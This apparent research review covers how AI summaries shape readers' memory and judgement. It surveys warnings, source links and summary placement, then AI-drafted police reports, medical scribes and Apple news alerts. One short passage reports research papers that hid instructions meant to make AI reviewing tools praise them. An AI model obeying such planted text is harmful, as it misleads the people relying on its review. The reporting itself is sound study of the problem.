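Warnings can also lead people to reject details that a later account reported correctly, which psychologists call the tainted truth effect. Smołka and Rubínová cite work by Echterhoff and colleagues that found this effect. In Smołka and Rubínová's own experiment, warned people chose the right answer for correctly repeated details 72% of the time, compared with 74.5% for people who weren't warned. That gap could easily be chance, although a second analysis found some sign of harm on the same test. The risk matters for AI summaries because most of what they contain is usually true.

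### Warnings before reading, and AI labels

A notice at the top of a summary warns people before they read it. Karanian and colleagues describe two ways such a warning could work. Readers might examine the account more closely and remember any false detail together with its source, or they might pay less attention to the whole account and so learn less of it, true or false. Someone reading an AI summary to learn from it would want only the first effect.

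The evidence is mixed on whether paying close attention to a false account protects memory. Greene and colleagues showed people pictures of a burglary and then a paragraph with false details. People who had read a warning beforehand spent longer on the paragraph and later made fewer errors, which suggests that they read it more closely. But in a brain-scanning study by Baym and Gonsalves, people remembered the event more accurately if certain regions had been more active while they received the false account. Those regions are usually more active when attention drifts away from the outside world, so paying less attention to the account may have protected these people's memories.

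The burglary-film experiment by Karanian and colleagues compared warnings given before and after the spoken synopsis. One group learned beforehand that the researchers did not know where the synopsis came from and could not verify it. Another group received a warning afterwards, and a third received none. On the final test of 24 four-choice questions, both warned groups were less likely than the unwarned group to choose the false details. Each group had only 21 or 22 people, too few to establish whether warning people before or after the synopsis works better.

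It is much easier for a product to show a warning before reading than after. A warning after reading has to arrive when someone is about to rely on memory, and document-reading software can't detect that the manager is in a meeting on Friday and about to answer a question.

An AI label gives readers less information than any of these warnings. It identifies the writer, but readers have to work out for themselves that the text may be wrong, what sort of mistake to expect and what to do about it. The label in the experiment by Sim, Eiger and Kohno made no significant difference to memory. That isn't evidence against warnings in general, because the successful ones gave people a reason to doubt the account and often included instructions about which source to answer from.

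Audits of AI summaries would let a publisher replace a general label with a warning about a common error and how to catch it, even without knowing which sentence is wrong. A hypothetical notice above the clinic summary might read: "This tool often leaves out how many sites or people a finding applies to. Check the report before you repeat a result." Even a good notice would probably become less effective with repetition. People in the experiments saw a warning once, on a screen that some of them could not skip, while an office worker might see the same notice twenty times a day.

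### Links from a summary to its source

A reader who takes a warning seriously still has to find the relevant passage, which may be on page 40 of the source. A provenance link leads from a statement in a summary to the source passage that supports it. In *Traceable Text* (2024), Hita Kambhamettu and colleagues propose attaching these links to phrases instead of whole sentences or paragraphs.

The slanted summary of the clinic report reads, "The scheme cut waiting times by a quarter at one clinic and by a third at another, and staff at both want to keep it." With a single link at the end, the reader would have to work out which passage supports each of the three claims. Phrase-level links would lead from "by a quarter at one clinic" and "by a third at another" to the figure for each clinic, and from the last clause to the interviews with staff. If the report doesn't support one of the phrases,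 the reader should find either no link or one that leads to a passage about something else.

Kambhamettu and colleagues ran a usability study in which people answered questions that required inspecting both a summary and its source. With links between the two texts, people answered faster and more accurately, and accuracy improved most when the summary contained hallucinations (statements the model had made up). When people used the links on texts that interested them personally, some started from the summary and others from the source. The researchers caution that they tested only one kind of source text and a narrow kind of question. People also had both texts in front of them, so the study shows that links make checking easier, but not what people would remember a week later.

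Links are less useful against omissions, because the summary has no phrase about the other three clinics to link from. The manager might still notice those clinics if the first link took her to a table of all five, but that depends on how the report sets out its results. Links from the report back to the summary could help more. If every passage the summary used were highlighted in the report, a long stretch without highlighting would show her where to look.

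A link also protects only the people who follow it. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that Google users were less likely to click on links when an AI summary appeared in the results. If most readers of the clinic summary never click, the links may even do some harm by making the text look as if someone has checked it.

Experiments by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, published in 2025, suggest that providing links isn't enough. People learned about a practical topic either from an AI answer or through ordinary web search, then wrote advice on it for somebody else. Those who had used AI developed shallower knowledge and wrote sparser, less original advice. In one experiment the AI answer included links to web pages, but people still learned less deeply than those who had searched the web. Melumad and Yun argue that web search makes people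 find, read and combine sources themselves, whereas an AI answer does this for them and leaves them little motivation to go further.

This result is compatible with the success of phrase-level links, because Kambhamettu and colleagues gave people questions that they could answer only by checking, while Melumad and Yun let people decide whether to open a link. Most readers of a summary have that choice too. A link is therefore likely to be more useful to a lawyer who must verify every sentence than to a manager with ten minutes before a meeting. Melumad and Yun measured what people felt they had learned and the advice they wrote, so their experiments don't show whether anyone misremembered a source.

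Some designers have instead put the AI text inside the document, so that readers see the original alongside it. Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software*, tested comments that a language model writes beside a selected passage. In three online experiments, people read documents of about 500 words and two hours later took a multiple-choice test on each. They preferred notes beside the text to a separate chat window, and they preferred to choose the passages themselves rather than let the model choose.

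The third experiment compared six kinds of note that left different amounts of work to the reader, from ready-made summaries to practice questions. How much the AI did had no measurable effect on comprehension, which is mildly reassuring for people who let a model write their notes. Unlike most studies of layout, this one tested people after a delay. But the documents were short and written for readers aged about 13 or 14, so even a shallow reading may have been enough to answer the six multiple-choice questions. The study also didn't test whether people would later attribute an error in a note to the document, only how well they understood the material in general.

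Joshi and Vogel describe an earlier study, by Kreijkes and colleagues, that did find a benefit from effort. High-school students studied texts by taking notes, by taking notes with a chatbot available, or by only asking the chatbot questions. Three days later, both groups that had taken notes did better than the group that hadn't. The students still preferred asking the chatbot, because it was more enjoyable and less work. Designers face the same problem with source links, since readers tend to avoid the effort that would help them.

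### Whether to read the summary first

Moving a summary requires no effort from the reader. Wang and colleagues tested how much a summary's position matters with 278 American adults who imagined buying a product for a friend. The four products were a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. People rated each product on five-point scales after reading the seller's description, again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and once more after reading the other.

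The researchers took summaries from Amazon and edited each by hand into a positive and a negative version that covered the same features. For example, a camera with fast autofocus in one version had slow autofocus in the other. The reviews for each product were either all favourable or all unfavourable. The summary agreed with the reviews for half of the products each person saw and conflicted with them for the other half.

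The table shows how far people's attitudes moved towards the summary's verdict, in points on the five-point scale. The figures are estimates from the researchers' statistical model for someone whose previous rating was average.

| AI summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Average of the two | 0.89 | 0.39 |

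On average, a summary had more than twice as much influence when people read it first. Customer reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or later. Negative summaries had much more effect than positive ones, perhaps partly because sellers' descriptions had already given people a good opinion of the product, so it could fall further than it could rise.

Wang and colleagues conclude that whichever source people read first anchors their judgement. However, they measured how ratings changed immediately after each source, and some of the summary's influence may have disappeared by the final rating. When the two sources conflicted, people changed their attitude ratings 77.5% of the time after reading the reviews and 53.8% of the time after reading the summary. People who start with a misleading summary can apparently still recover by reading the original material. The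 greater danger is to people who read only the summary, which is easy to do when it appears at the top of a page.

People were not very good at recognising this influence. The AI summary moved their ratings more than the reviews did in 27% to 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6%. Several said that they trusted people over AI. A notice intended to make readers more sceptical may therefore have little effect on those who already consider themselves sceptical.

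The edited summaries were more one-sided than real ones, which probably increased their effect. The experiment measured attitudes and intentions to buy, but not memory, so a person might have come to like the camera less while remembering every review correctly.

The experiment by Profeti and Pinzauti did test memory, and found that reading the summary first helped. Its 36 participants, all native Chinese speakers, read three articles of about 1,300 words each on urban heat, gene editing and the supply of computer chips. Twelve of them had no summaries. The other 24 each read one AI summary before its article and another afterwards, and could open the third while reading. Participants were tested shortly after each article.

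| Measure | Summary before | Summary during | Summary after | No summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on questions the summary covered | 83.3% | 56.8% | 64.1% | – |
| Correct on all questions | 69.9% | 53.3% | 56.2% | 51.0% |
| Free recall, out of 10 | 5.50 | 5.54 | 5.56 | 5.40 |
| Time spent on the summary, in seconds | 132.5 | 100.3 | 69.5 | – |

Reading the summary before the article helped people recognise the points it covered. It made no meaningful difference to how well they answered questions that only the article could answer, or reconstructed the article in their own words. Profeti and Pinzauti suggest that an early summary gives readers a framework, as a headline can. Extra reading time also explained part of the advantage, since people spent almost twice as long on a summary when it came first. Adjusting for this reduced the advantage over reading the summary afterwards from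 21 percentage points to 16.

The two experiments don't conflict about reading order, because their summaries contained different things. Reading a summary first gives people a framework, which can help them learn accurate points but can also prepare them to accept a slanted verdict. If the manager's summary includes "in two of the five clinics", reading it first should help her find and remember that result. If it omits that limit, she may read the whole report as a success story. She can't know in advance which kind of summary she has, so when the details matter, it is safest to read the report first, or at least to read it after the summary. The Milan experiment gave summaries to 24 people and tested participants a few minutes later, so its result is too weak to justify putting every summary at the top of the page.

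### Paragraphs and bullet points

Profeti and Pinzauti also compared summaries written as a paragraph with summaries in bullet points. The researchers had deliberately put plausible false statements in the summaries, and the test on each article offered two of these as wrong answers. People who had read bullet points chose an average of 1.06 of the two false statements, compared with 0.58 for people who had read a paragraph.

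The thesis reports an odds ratio of 5.93, although 53% compared with 29% corresponds to an odds ratio of only about 2.8. The higher figure comes from a statistical model, and it is probably higher because the model allows for some people being more prone to accept lures than others, which usually raises the ratio. Its margin of error runs from 1.63 to 21.5, so the effect could be modest or very large. We would expect a range this wide from a comparison between two groups drawn from 24 people.

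The two summary formats also differed in content, although Profeti and Pinzauti describe them as identical. In the English translations, the bullet points run to about 150 words and the paragraphs to about 270. One lure concerned how much sunlight aged asphalt reflects. The article put this at about 12%, and both summaries mentioned a false figure of about 22%. The paragraph added that measured values are generally much lower, which gave its readers a partial correction. The bullet point had no such caution and also stated that asphalt reflects more as it ages.

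Another lure could not have come from either summary. People had to complete the sequence "guide, cut, and …", and the lure was "restore", but both summaries gave the correct word, "repair". Anyone who chose "restore" had made an ordinary mistake rather than absorbed a false statement from the AI.

The experiment therefore can't show that bullet points themselves make people accept false details. But it suggests that they might do so indirectly, because a writer who shortens a paragraph to a line has to cut something, often a qualification such as "though measured values generally remain much lower". An experiment that used the same words in both layouts could separate the effect of the format from the effect of the cuts.

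### Writing down what you remember first

The manager can write down what she remembers of the report before she opens the summary, without any redesign of the product. This should help because recalling something usually strengthens the memory of it. If she has just written "shorter waits in two of five clinics", she should also notice more easily that the summary mentions no number. Tousignant, Hall and Loftus's principle of discrepancy detection predicts that noticing the conflict will protect her memory.

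But an early memory test can make people more vulnerable to misinformation. In a 2009 study, Jason Chan, Ayanna Thomas and John Bulevich showed people an episode of the television thriller *24*. Some then answered questions about it while others played a computer game. Afterward, everyone listened to a summary that got some details wrong. On the final test, those who had already answered questions were more likely to report the false details. Karanian and colleagues list several later studies with the same outcome and describe it as typical.

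One explanation is that questions show people which details matter, so they pay attention when the summary mentions a detail they have just tried to remember, and learn the false version particularly well. The effect of an initial test also depends on how the misinformation is presented. In a 2013 study, Jessica LaPaglia and Chan found that the test made people less suggestible when the false details came in misleading questions, but more suggestible when they came in a narrative, which an AI summary resembles much more closely.

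Whether an early memory test protects people or harms them seems to depend on how they treat a difference between their own answer and the later account. If they think the account is reliable, they will use it to correct their answer. If they know it may be wrong, the difference gives them a reason to keep their answer or check it. Warnings appear to move people from the first response to the second. Everyone in the burglary-film experiment had taken a memory test before hearing the false synopsis, which usually makes people more suggestible, but a warning still reduced the number of false details they chose. Karanian and colleagues cite a study by Thomas and colleagues that also found that warnings protected people after an initial test.

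The manager has a further advantage over the people in these experiments, who could not look at their first answers when they took the final test. On Friday she can read the note she wrote on Monday instead of relying on her memory, which the summary may have changed.

The note has to be detailed enough to show where it conflicts with the summary. "They tried a new system and it helped" is consistent with the faulty summary, so it would only reassure her that the summary is right. She should write the note soon after reading the report, while she still remembers the details, and include how many clinics improved and how many did not. If the note and the summary disagree, only the report can settle the matter, since she may have made the mistake herself.

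The table lists the designs with the outcome that each trial measured.

| Design | Evidence | Result | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning after a misleading account | Blank and Launay, a meta-analysis | Misinformation effect roughly halved | Memory of events |
| General warning after an account of one of several similar events | Smołka and Rubínová, 298 people | Fewer false details on one test of three, no clear gain in correct answers | Memory of videos |
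| Warning before or after an unverified account | Karanian and colleagues, 65 people | Fewer false details chosen | Memory of a film |
| AI label on a summary | Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 328 people | No significant difference | Memory of a video |
| Phrase-level links | *Traceable Text*, a usability study | Faster and more accurate checking | Answers with both texts available |
| Web links beside an AI answer | Melumad and Yun | Shallower learning than from web search | Reported learning and written advice |
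| AI notes beside the text | Joshi and Vogel, three experiments | People preferred them to a chat window; the amount of AI involvement had no measurable effect on comprehension | Preferences, and comprehension after two hours |
| Summary before the original material | Wang and colleagues, 278 people | Summary had more influence | Attitudes and intention to buy |
| Summary before the article | Profeti and Pinzauti, 24 people with summaries | Better recognition of points it covered, no change in free recall | Memory shortly after reading |
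| Bullet points instead of a paragraph | Profeti and Pinzauti, the same 24 people | More lures chosen, but the wording also differed | Memory shortly after reading |
| Memory test before a misleading account | Chan, Thomas and Bulevich | More false details reported | Memory of a television episode |

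## Summaries as official records and the rules for checking them

Most of those designs assume that the reader can still open the source document. When an AI summary becomes the official record of an event, later readers may see nothing else, and the person who signed it may have to testify that it is true. This already happens with American police reports, and California and Utah have passed laws on how officers must sign and label them.

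### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

A police report is usually the only written record of an arrest or a car crash. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* explains that officers who testify months or years later typically rely on their reports to get the details right. Draft One, a tool from the body-camera maker Axon, writes the first draft of these reports.

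The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, describes how officers write reports with AI. The officer uploads the recording and selects a type of incident, such as a traffic violation. Software transcribes the audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative, leaving brackets where the officer should add details. The officer then fills in the brackets, edits the text and signs it. Draft One and its competitor Truleo did not use the recording's images, so officers had a reason to describe aloud what they saw. Other products start from typed facts or a spoken interview, and some also analyse video.

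In December 2025, a draft police report in Heber City, Utah, stated that an officer had turned into a frog. According to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026), the officer's camera had picked up dialogue from a Disney film playing in the background. An officer reviewing the draft would notice that error, but a project at Carnegie Mellon University found one that is much easier to miss. The model's input stated that an assault victim had not gone to a medical facility but gave no reason, and the report stated that the victim had refused to go. People make the same kind of addition when they hear that a man dropped a delicate pitcher and later remember hearing that he broke it.

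*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that such additions, as well as omissions, could weaken a strong prosecution case or strengthen a weak one, although it notes that officers also leave things out when they write without AI.

Officers using Draft One check the text largely against their own memories. A 2025 investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reprinted by Techdirt, found that officers sign a statement that they have reviewed the report and made it consistent with their recollection. By then they have read the draft, which could have changed what they remember. *Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024) describes Matt Gilmore, a police sergeant in Oklahoma City who had searched for suspects with his dog for nearly an hour. His draft mentioned the colour of the suspects' car, which another officer had said aloud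 but Gilmore did not remember hearing.

The colour may well be right, but an officer in that position who rereads the report a year later and then testifies may believe that he remembers it himself, and a defence lawyer will have no way to find out what he knew on the day. In *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2024) gives this effect on memory and evidence as one reason to ban the practice. The recording and the officer's memory are separate pieces of evidence, and an AI draft mixes them before the officer has written down what he remembers.

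Police officers can mix up their sources even when they don't use AI. *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* compared witness statements written by officers with what the witnesses had said, and 13 of the statements contained information the witness had not given. The paper suggests that some officers had learned a detail elsewhere, for example from another witness, and misremembered where it came from. A fair test of an AI draft would therefore compare it with what officers write unaided, as well as with the recording.

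### The laws in California and Utah

California's SB 524 became law in October 2025. GovBuddy's *SB 524* (2025) reproduces the final text, and Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663* still showed it as current in August 2026. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out Utah's SB 180, which is older and much shorter than California's law.

| | California, SB 524 | Utah, SB 180 |
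|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 7 May 2025 |
| Notice in the report | Names each AI program and states that AI wrote all or part of the report | States that the report contains AI-generated content |
| What the officer signs | That they reviewed the report and the facts are true and correct | That they read and reviewed it for accuracy |
| First AI draft | The agency keeps it as long as the report | No requirement |
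| Audit trail | Who used the AI, and which footage it used | No requirement |

The duty to keep the first draft matters most for questions about memory. If the report mentions the colour of a car, a court can check the draft to see whether the officer or the software added that detail. But the court can't tell from the draft whether the officer remembered the details he left unchanged. Under the law, a draft is also not the officer's statement, presumably so that lawyers can't treat an error he corrected as something he once claimed.

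Two supporters of the bill disagreed about whether Draft One could meet the requirement to keep the first draft. The California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored the bill, told legislators that the software could already do everything the bill required and agencies would only need to adjust its settings. EFF argued that Draft One could not comply, because it deleted the draft when the officer closed the window. EFF had the better evidence. An Axon product manager had told a roundtable that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", and explained that the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers.

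The Peace Officers Research Association of California opposed the bill. It argued that a notice could make a report look unreliable even if the officer had used AI only to correct grammar, and that defence lawyers would exploit this. It also feared that officers would break the rules by using a spell-checker. The law's definition seems to exclude spell-checkers, since it covers systems that draft a narrative from recordings or from an officer's dictation. The objection to the notice is harder to answer, because a judge can't tell from a general label which sentence to doubt.

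Neither law requires officers to replay the recording or to write down what they remember before they see the draft. An officer who reads the draft once and finds nothing surprising could honestly sign Utah's certification.

The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 205*, as introduced in January 2026, would have extended the notice and certification requirements to records made with a wider range of AI technology. According to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), the Senate passed the bill 28 to 0, but on 6 March the House struck out its enacting clause, which ended it.

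### Prosecutors' objections and the case for the tools

Some prosecutors don't think an officer's signature is enough. In September 2024 the prosecutors' office in King County, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept any report written with the help of AI. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) describes the office as the first in the country to announce such a policy publicly. In November 2026, R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026) described the refusal as still in effect.

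Senior prosecutor Daniel Clark wrote the memo, which GeekWire published. He had seen an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene. Clark wrote that a busy officer could easily miss such an error and then swear in court that the report was accurate. If the officer later blamed the AI, there would be no draft to prove it, and the officer could not show that certifying a false report was an oversight. Keeping drafts, as California now requires, would help the officer prove where the error came from, but it wouldn't prevent the officer from signing the false report.

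According to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026), Kym Worthy, the prosecutor for Wayne County, Michigan, has warned police chiefs that AI errors can jeopardise cases and is preparing a policy.

Police forces that use the tools say they save time and improve reports. Axon claims that Draft One halves the time an officer spends writing, and a Heber City sergeant said it saved him six to eight hours a week. Mike Collier, assistant police chief in Portage, Michigan, told the Daily Press that officers now say aloud what they observe as they arrive, which makes their reports more accurate. This is also a good argument about memory, because an officer who says "blue car, no plates" into the camera has recorded his own observation before any software could influence it.

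The evidence on time is less favourable. *No Man's Hand* (2024), by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of Draft One with 85 officers and 755 reports, which found no significant effect on writing time. The police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped the tool after a three-month trial. According to EFF, the deputy chief said that the time officers spent reviewing drafts had reduced the time saved. If so, a department that needs to save time has a reason to check drafts less carefully.

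The evidence on quality is mixed. In a 2026 study, Adams and colleagues asked 92 experienced supervisors to rate 80 reports from the trial without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. Twenty were AI-assisted, according to the ACLU. The supervisors found no difference in overall quality but rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. A difference that large would arise by chance about four times in 100, which is weak evidence when researchers test several measures at once. The supervisors also rated how accurate the reports seemed rather than counting errors.

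Axon says its own research shows that Draft One produces high-quality narratives. In its blind study, experts rated completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence, but not accuracy. A fluent report that named an officer who wasn't there could still have scored well.

### Medical notes and meetings

Doctors who use an AI scribe are expected to check the note before they sign it. At a hearing in California in May 2025, Dr. Brent Sugimoto described a patient with HIV who had mentioned pine needles in their yard. The AI recorded the patient as an intravenous drug user. The committee's analysis attributes the error to a statistical association between HIV and needles, which is a plausible guess. The doctor who heard the conversation could catch the error, but a colleague who read the note a year later would have little reason to doubt it and might treat the patient differently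 as a result.

Checking also uses up the time that scribes save. The ACLU quotes Adams on a 2026 study by Rotenstein and colleagues, which found that scribes saved about 13 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. If a doctor sees 20 patients in those eight hours, another 40 seconds of checking per note would cancel the saving.

There is less evidence on AI minutes of ordinary meetings. The closest evaluation covers a tool that turned audio from police video interviews with domestic abuse victims in Hertfordshire, England, into witness statements and other summaries. In the Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI*, evaluators Paul Walley and Helen Glasspoole-Bird found hallucinations, and the statements were harder to read than the average officer's. According to Adams, the tool also added 18.5 minutes of work per incident. This was the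 tool's first version, and later ones may do better.

In England witnesses sign their statements, so a victim who gives one is among the people expected to catch its errors. She knows what happened and what she said, but she may be distressed and may not feel able to correct a document that a police officer has handed her. Witnesses can also reread their statements before they testify, so an error she misses could influence her memory at either reading.

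Many organisations have the people who attended a meeting approve its minutes at the next one, so several people can check the minutes against their own memories of the discussion. But weeks may have passed by then, and most attendees will have read the draft before they try to remember what was said. Approval would be a stronger check if the secretary circulated the draft the same day, or if somebody kept handwritten notes to compare with it.

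### Apple's news alerts

Nobody checked Apple's news summaries before readers saw them. In late 2024 Apple introduced a feature that condensed several phone notifications into one short text. In December the BBC complained that the feature had turned its alerts into a false report that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering the head of an American health insurer, had shot himself. In January 2025, before Luke Littler had played the final of the world darts championship, another summary of BBC alerts described him as the winner.

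The text appeared under the BBC's name, so even a reader who remembered the alert perfectly would have credited the BBC with a claim it never made. In the news audits, assistants misattributed claims to broadcasters in their answers, whereas here the misattribution came from the design of the notification.

Apple first promised to make it clearer when a notification was a summary. Later in January it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps and put the remaining summaries in italics. It brought news summaries back in September 2025 with iOS 26, as an option with a warning that summarising could change a headline's meaning. Of these changes, only the suspension stopped readers from seeing the errors. Italics and warnings leave readers to check each summary by opening the story, which people read alerts largely to avoid doing.

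### Deliberate attempts to influence a summary

The errors described so far were accidental, but outsiders have also placed text in documents and web pages to influence what AI systems write about them. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* reported that 17 research papers, with lead authors at 14 institutions, contained instructions intended to make AI tools review them favourably. One professor defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who let AI do their work. Anyone who relies on an AI summary of a document faces the same risk of manipulation.

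The company that makes the software may have its own interests. Axon also makes Taser stun guns, which officers may have to describe in their reports. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, warns that such companies could train their AI to leave out the use of their products or make the products look good. He is arguing from incentives and does not report that any company has done this. An officer would find such a slant hard to notice because each sentence could be true.

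### Whether a human reviewer is enough

Axon tells its critics that an officer must edit, review and approve every report. This is an effective safeguard only if the officer knows something about the event that didn't come from the draft. Although anyone would notice the error in a report that says an officer turned into a frog, noticing that a report names the wrong officer requires independent knowledge of the event.

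Careful reading and long experience don't make up for missing knowledge. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon asked experienced police officers to correct reports that contained invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect had been holding a knife. They might have done better if they had been trained to edit AI text and had been working on a real case.

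The police, medical and news cases show that people sign and read faulty summaries, and they show what procedures exist to catch the errors. In those cases, nobody measured whether anyone's memory changed. Spearing and colleagues did measure this in a study of AI-generated police reports, though their participants were not officers recalling their own cases. Participants read about an incident and remembered it less well if the AI report contained misinformation. The false report also changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

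Spearing and colleagues tested two ways of checking the report. Some people looked for errors in it, and others watched the body-camera footage. The team described these safeguards as "largely effective" in the journal abstract, but said they gave "partial protection" in its conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). Either way, some of the harm probably remained.

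**Reviewing the draft from memory** is the quickest check, since the officer only has to read it. The result for people who looked for errors suggests that this can work when they search deliberately and remember the original fairly well. But it can't catch an error about something the officer never noticed, like the colour of the car. It also gets less reliable each day before the officer sees the draft, and a plausible draft may change the memory he is checking it against.

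**Review against the recording.** A recording doesn't fade, and the draft can't alter it, but replaying it takes time. Murphy and O'Brien report that Gilmore normally took 30 to 45 minutes to write a report, so replaying his hour-long search would have taken longer than writing the report himself. *Does automated feedback impact the acceptability of AI-generated police body worn camera review?* puts the share of police footage that anyone ever reviews at about 5%.

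Linking each sentence of the draft to the matching moment in the recording would make this check much faster, but it wouldn't help the officer find anything the draft had left out. The recording may also miss what happened behind the camera, and it can't show what the officer believed when he decided to use force, so a court needs his memory for that.

A second reader has no memory of writing the text and may read it more critically. But a supervisor who sees only the report has even less to check it against than the officer does. In the study by Adams and colleagues, supervisors did no better than chance at telling which reports AI had helped to write. They rated those reports as less accurate, yet approved them at the same rate as the others, about 22%.

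Having a supervisor compare the report with the recording is a much better check, but it costs far more because the department has to pay a second person to watch the footage. The police in Boulder, Colorado, tried a monthly audit that compared AI-assisted reports with footage. Suppose a department produces 1,000 such reports a month, 50 of them with a serious error, and audits 50 reports at random. On average, it will find two or three of the faulty reports. This is enough to warn the chief that the tool may have a problem, but about 47 faulty reports will still go to prosecutors.

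An officer could also write or dictate a short account before opening the draft, then use the recording to settle any differences between the two. *Law and (rec)order* describes a study of a similar method by Dawes and colleagues. After a training exercise, 11 officers wrote statements, watched footage from their own eyewear cameras and corrected what they had written. This removed some of their errors, but not all. With only 11 officers, all of whom saw the footage within about 15 minutes, the study can't show how well the method would work in practice.

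The earlier experiments on recalling before reading are a reason for some caution, because an initial test sometimes made people more likely to accept false details from a later account. But a saved account is still useful if the officer's memory changes afterwards, since a lawyer can compare it with the report. Recording the account would take a few minutes per incident, far less than replaying an hour of footage, though it would use some of the time the department bought the software to save.
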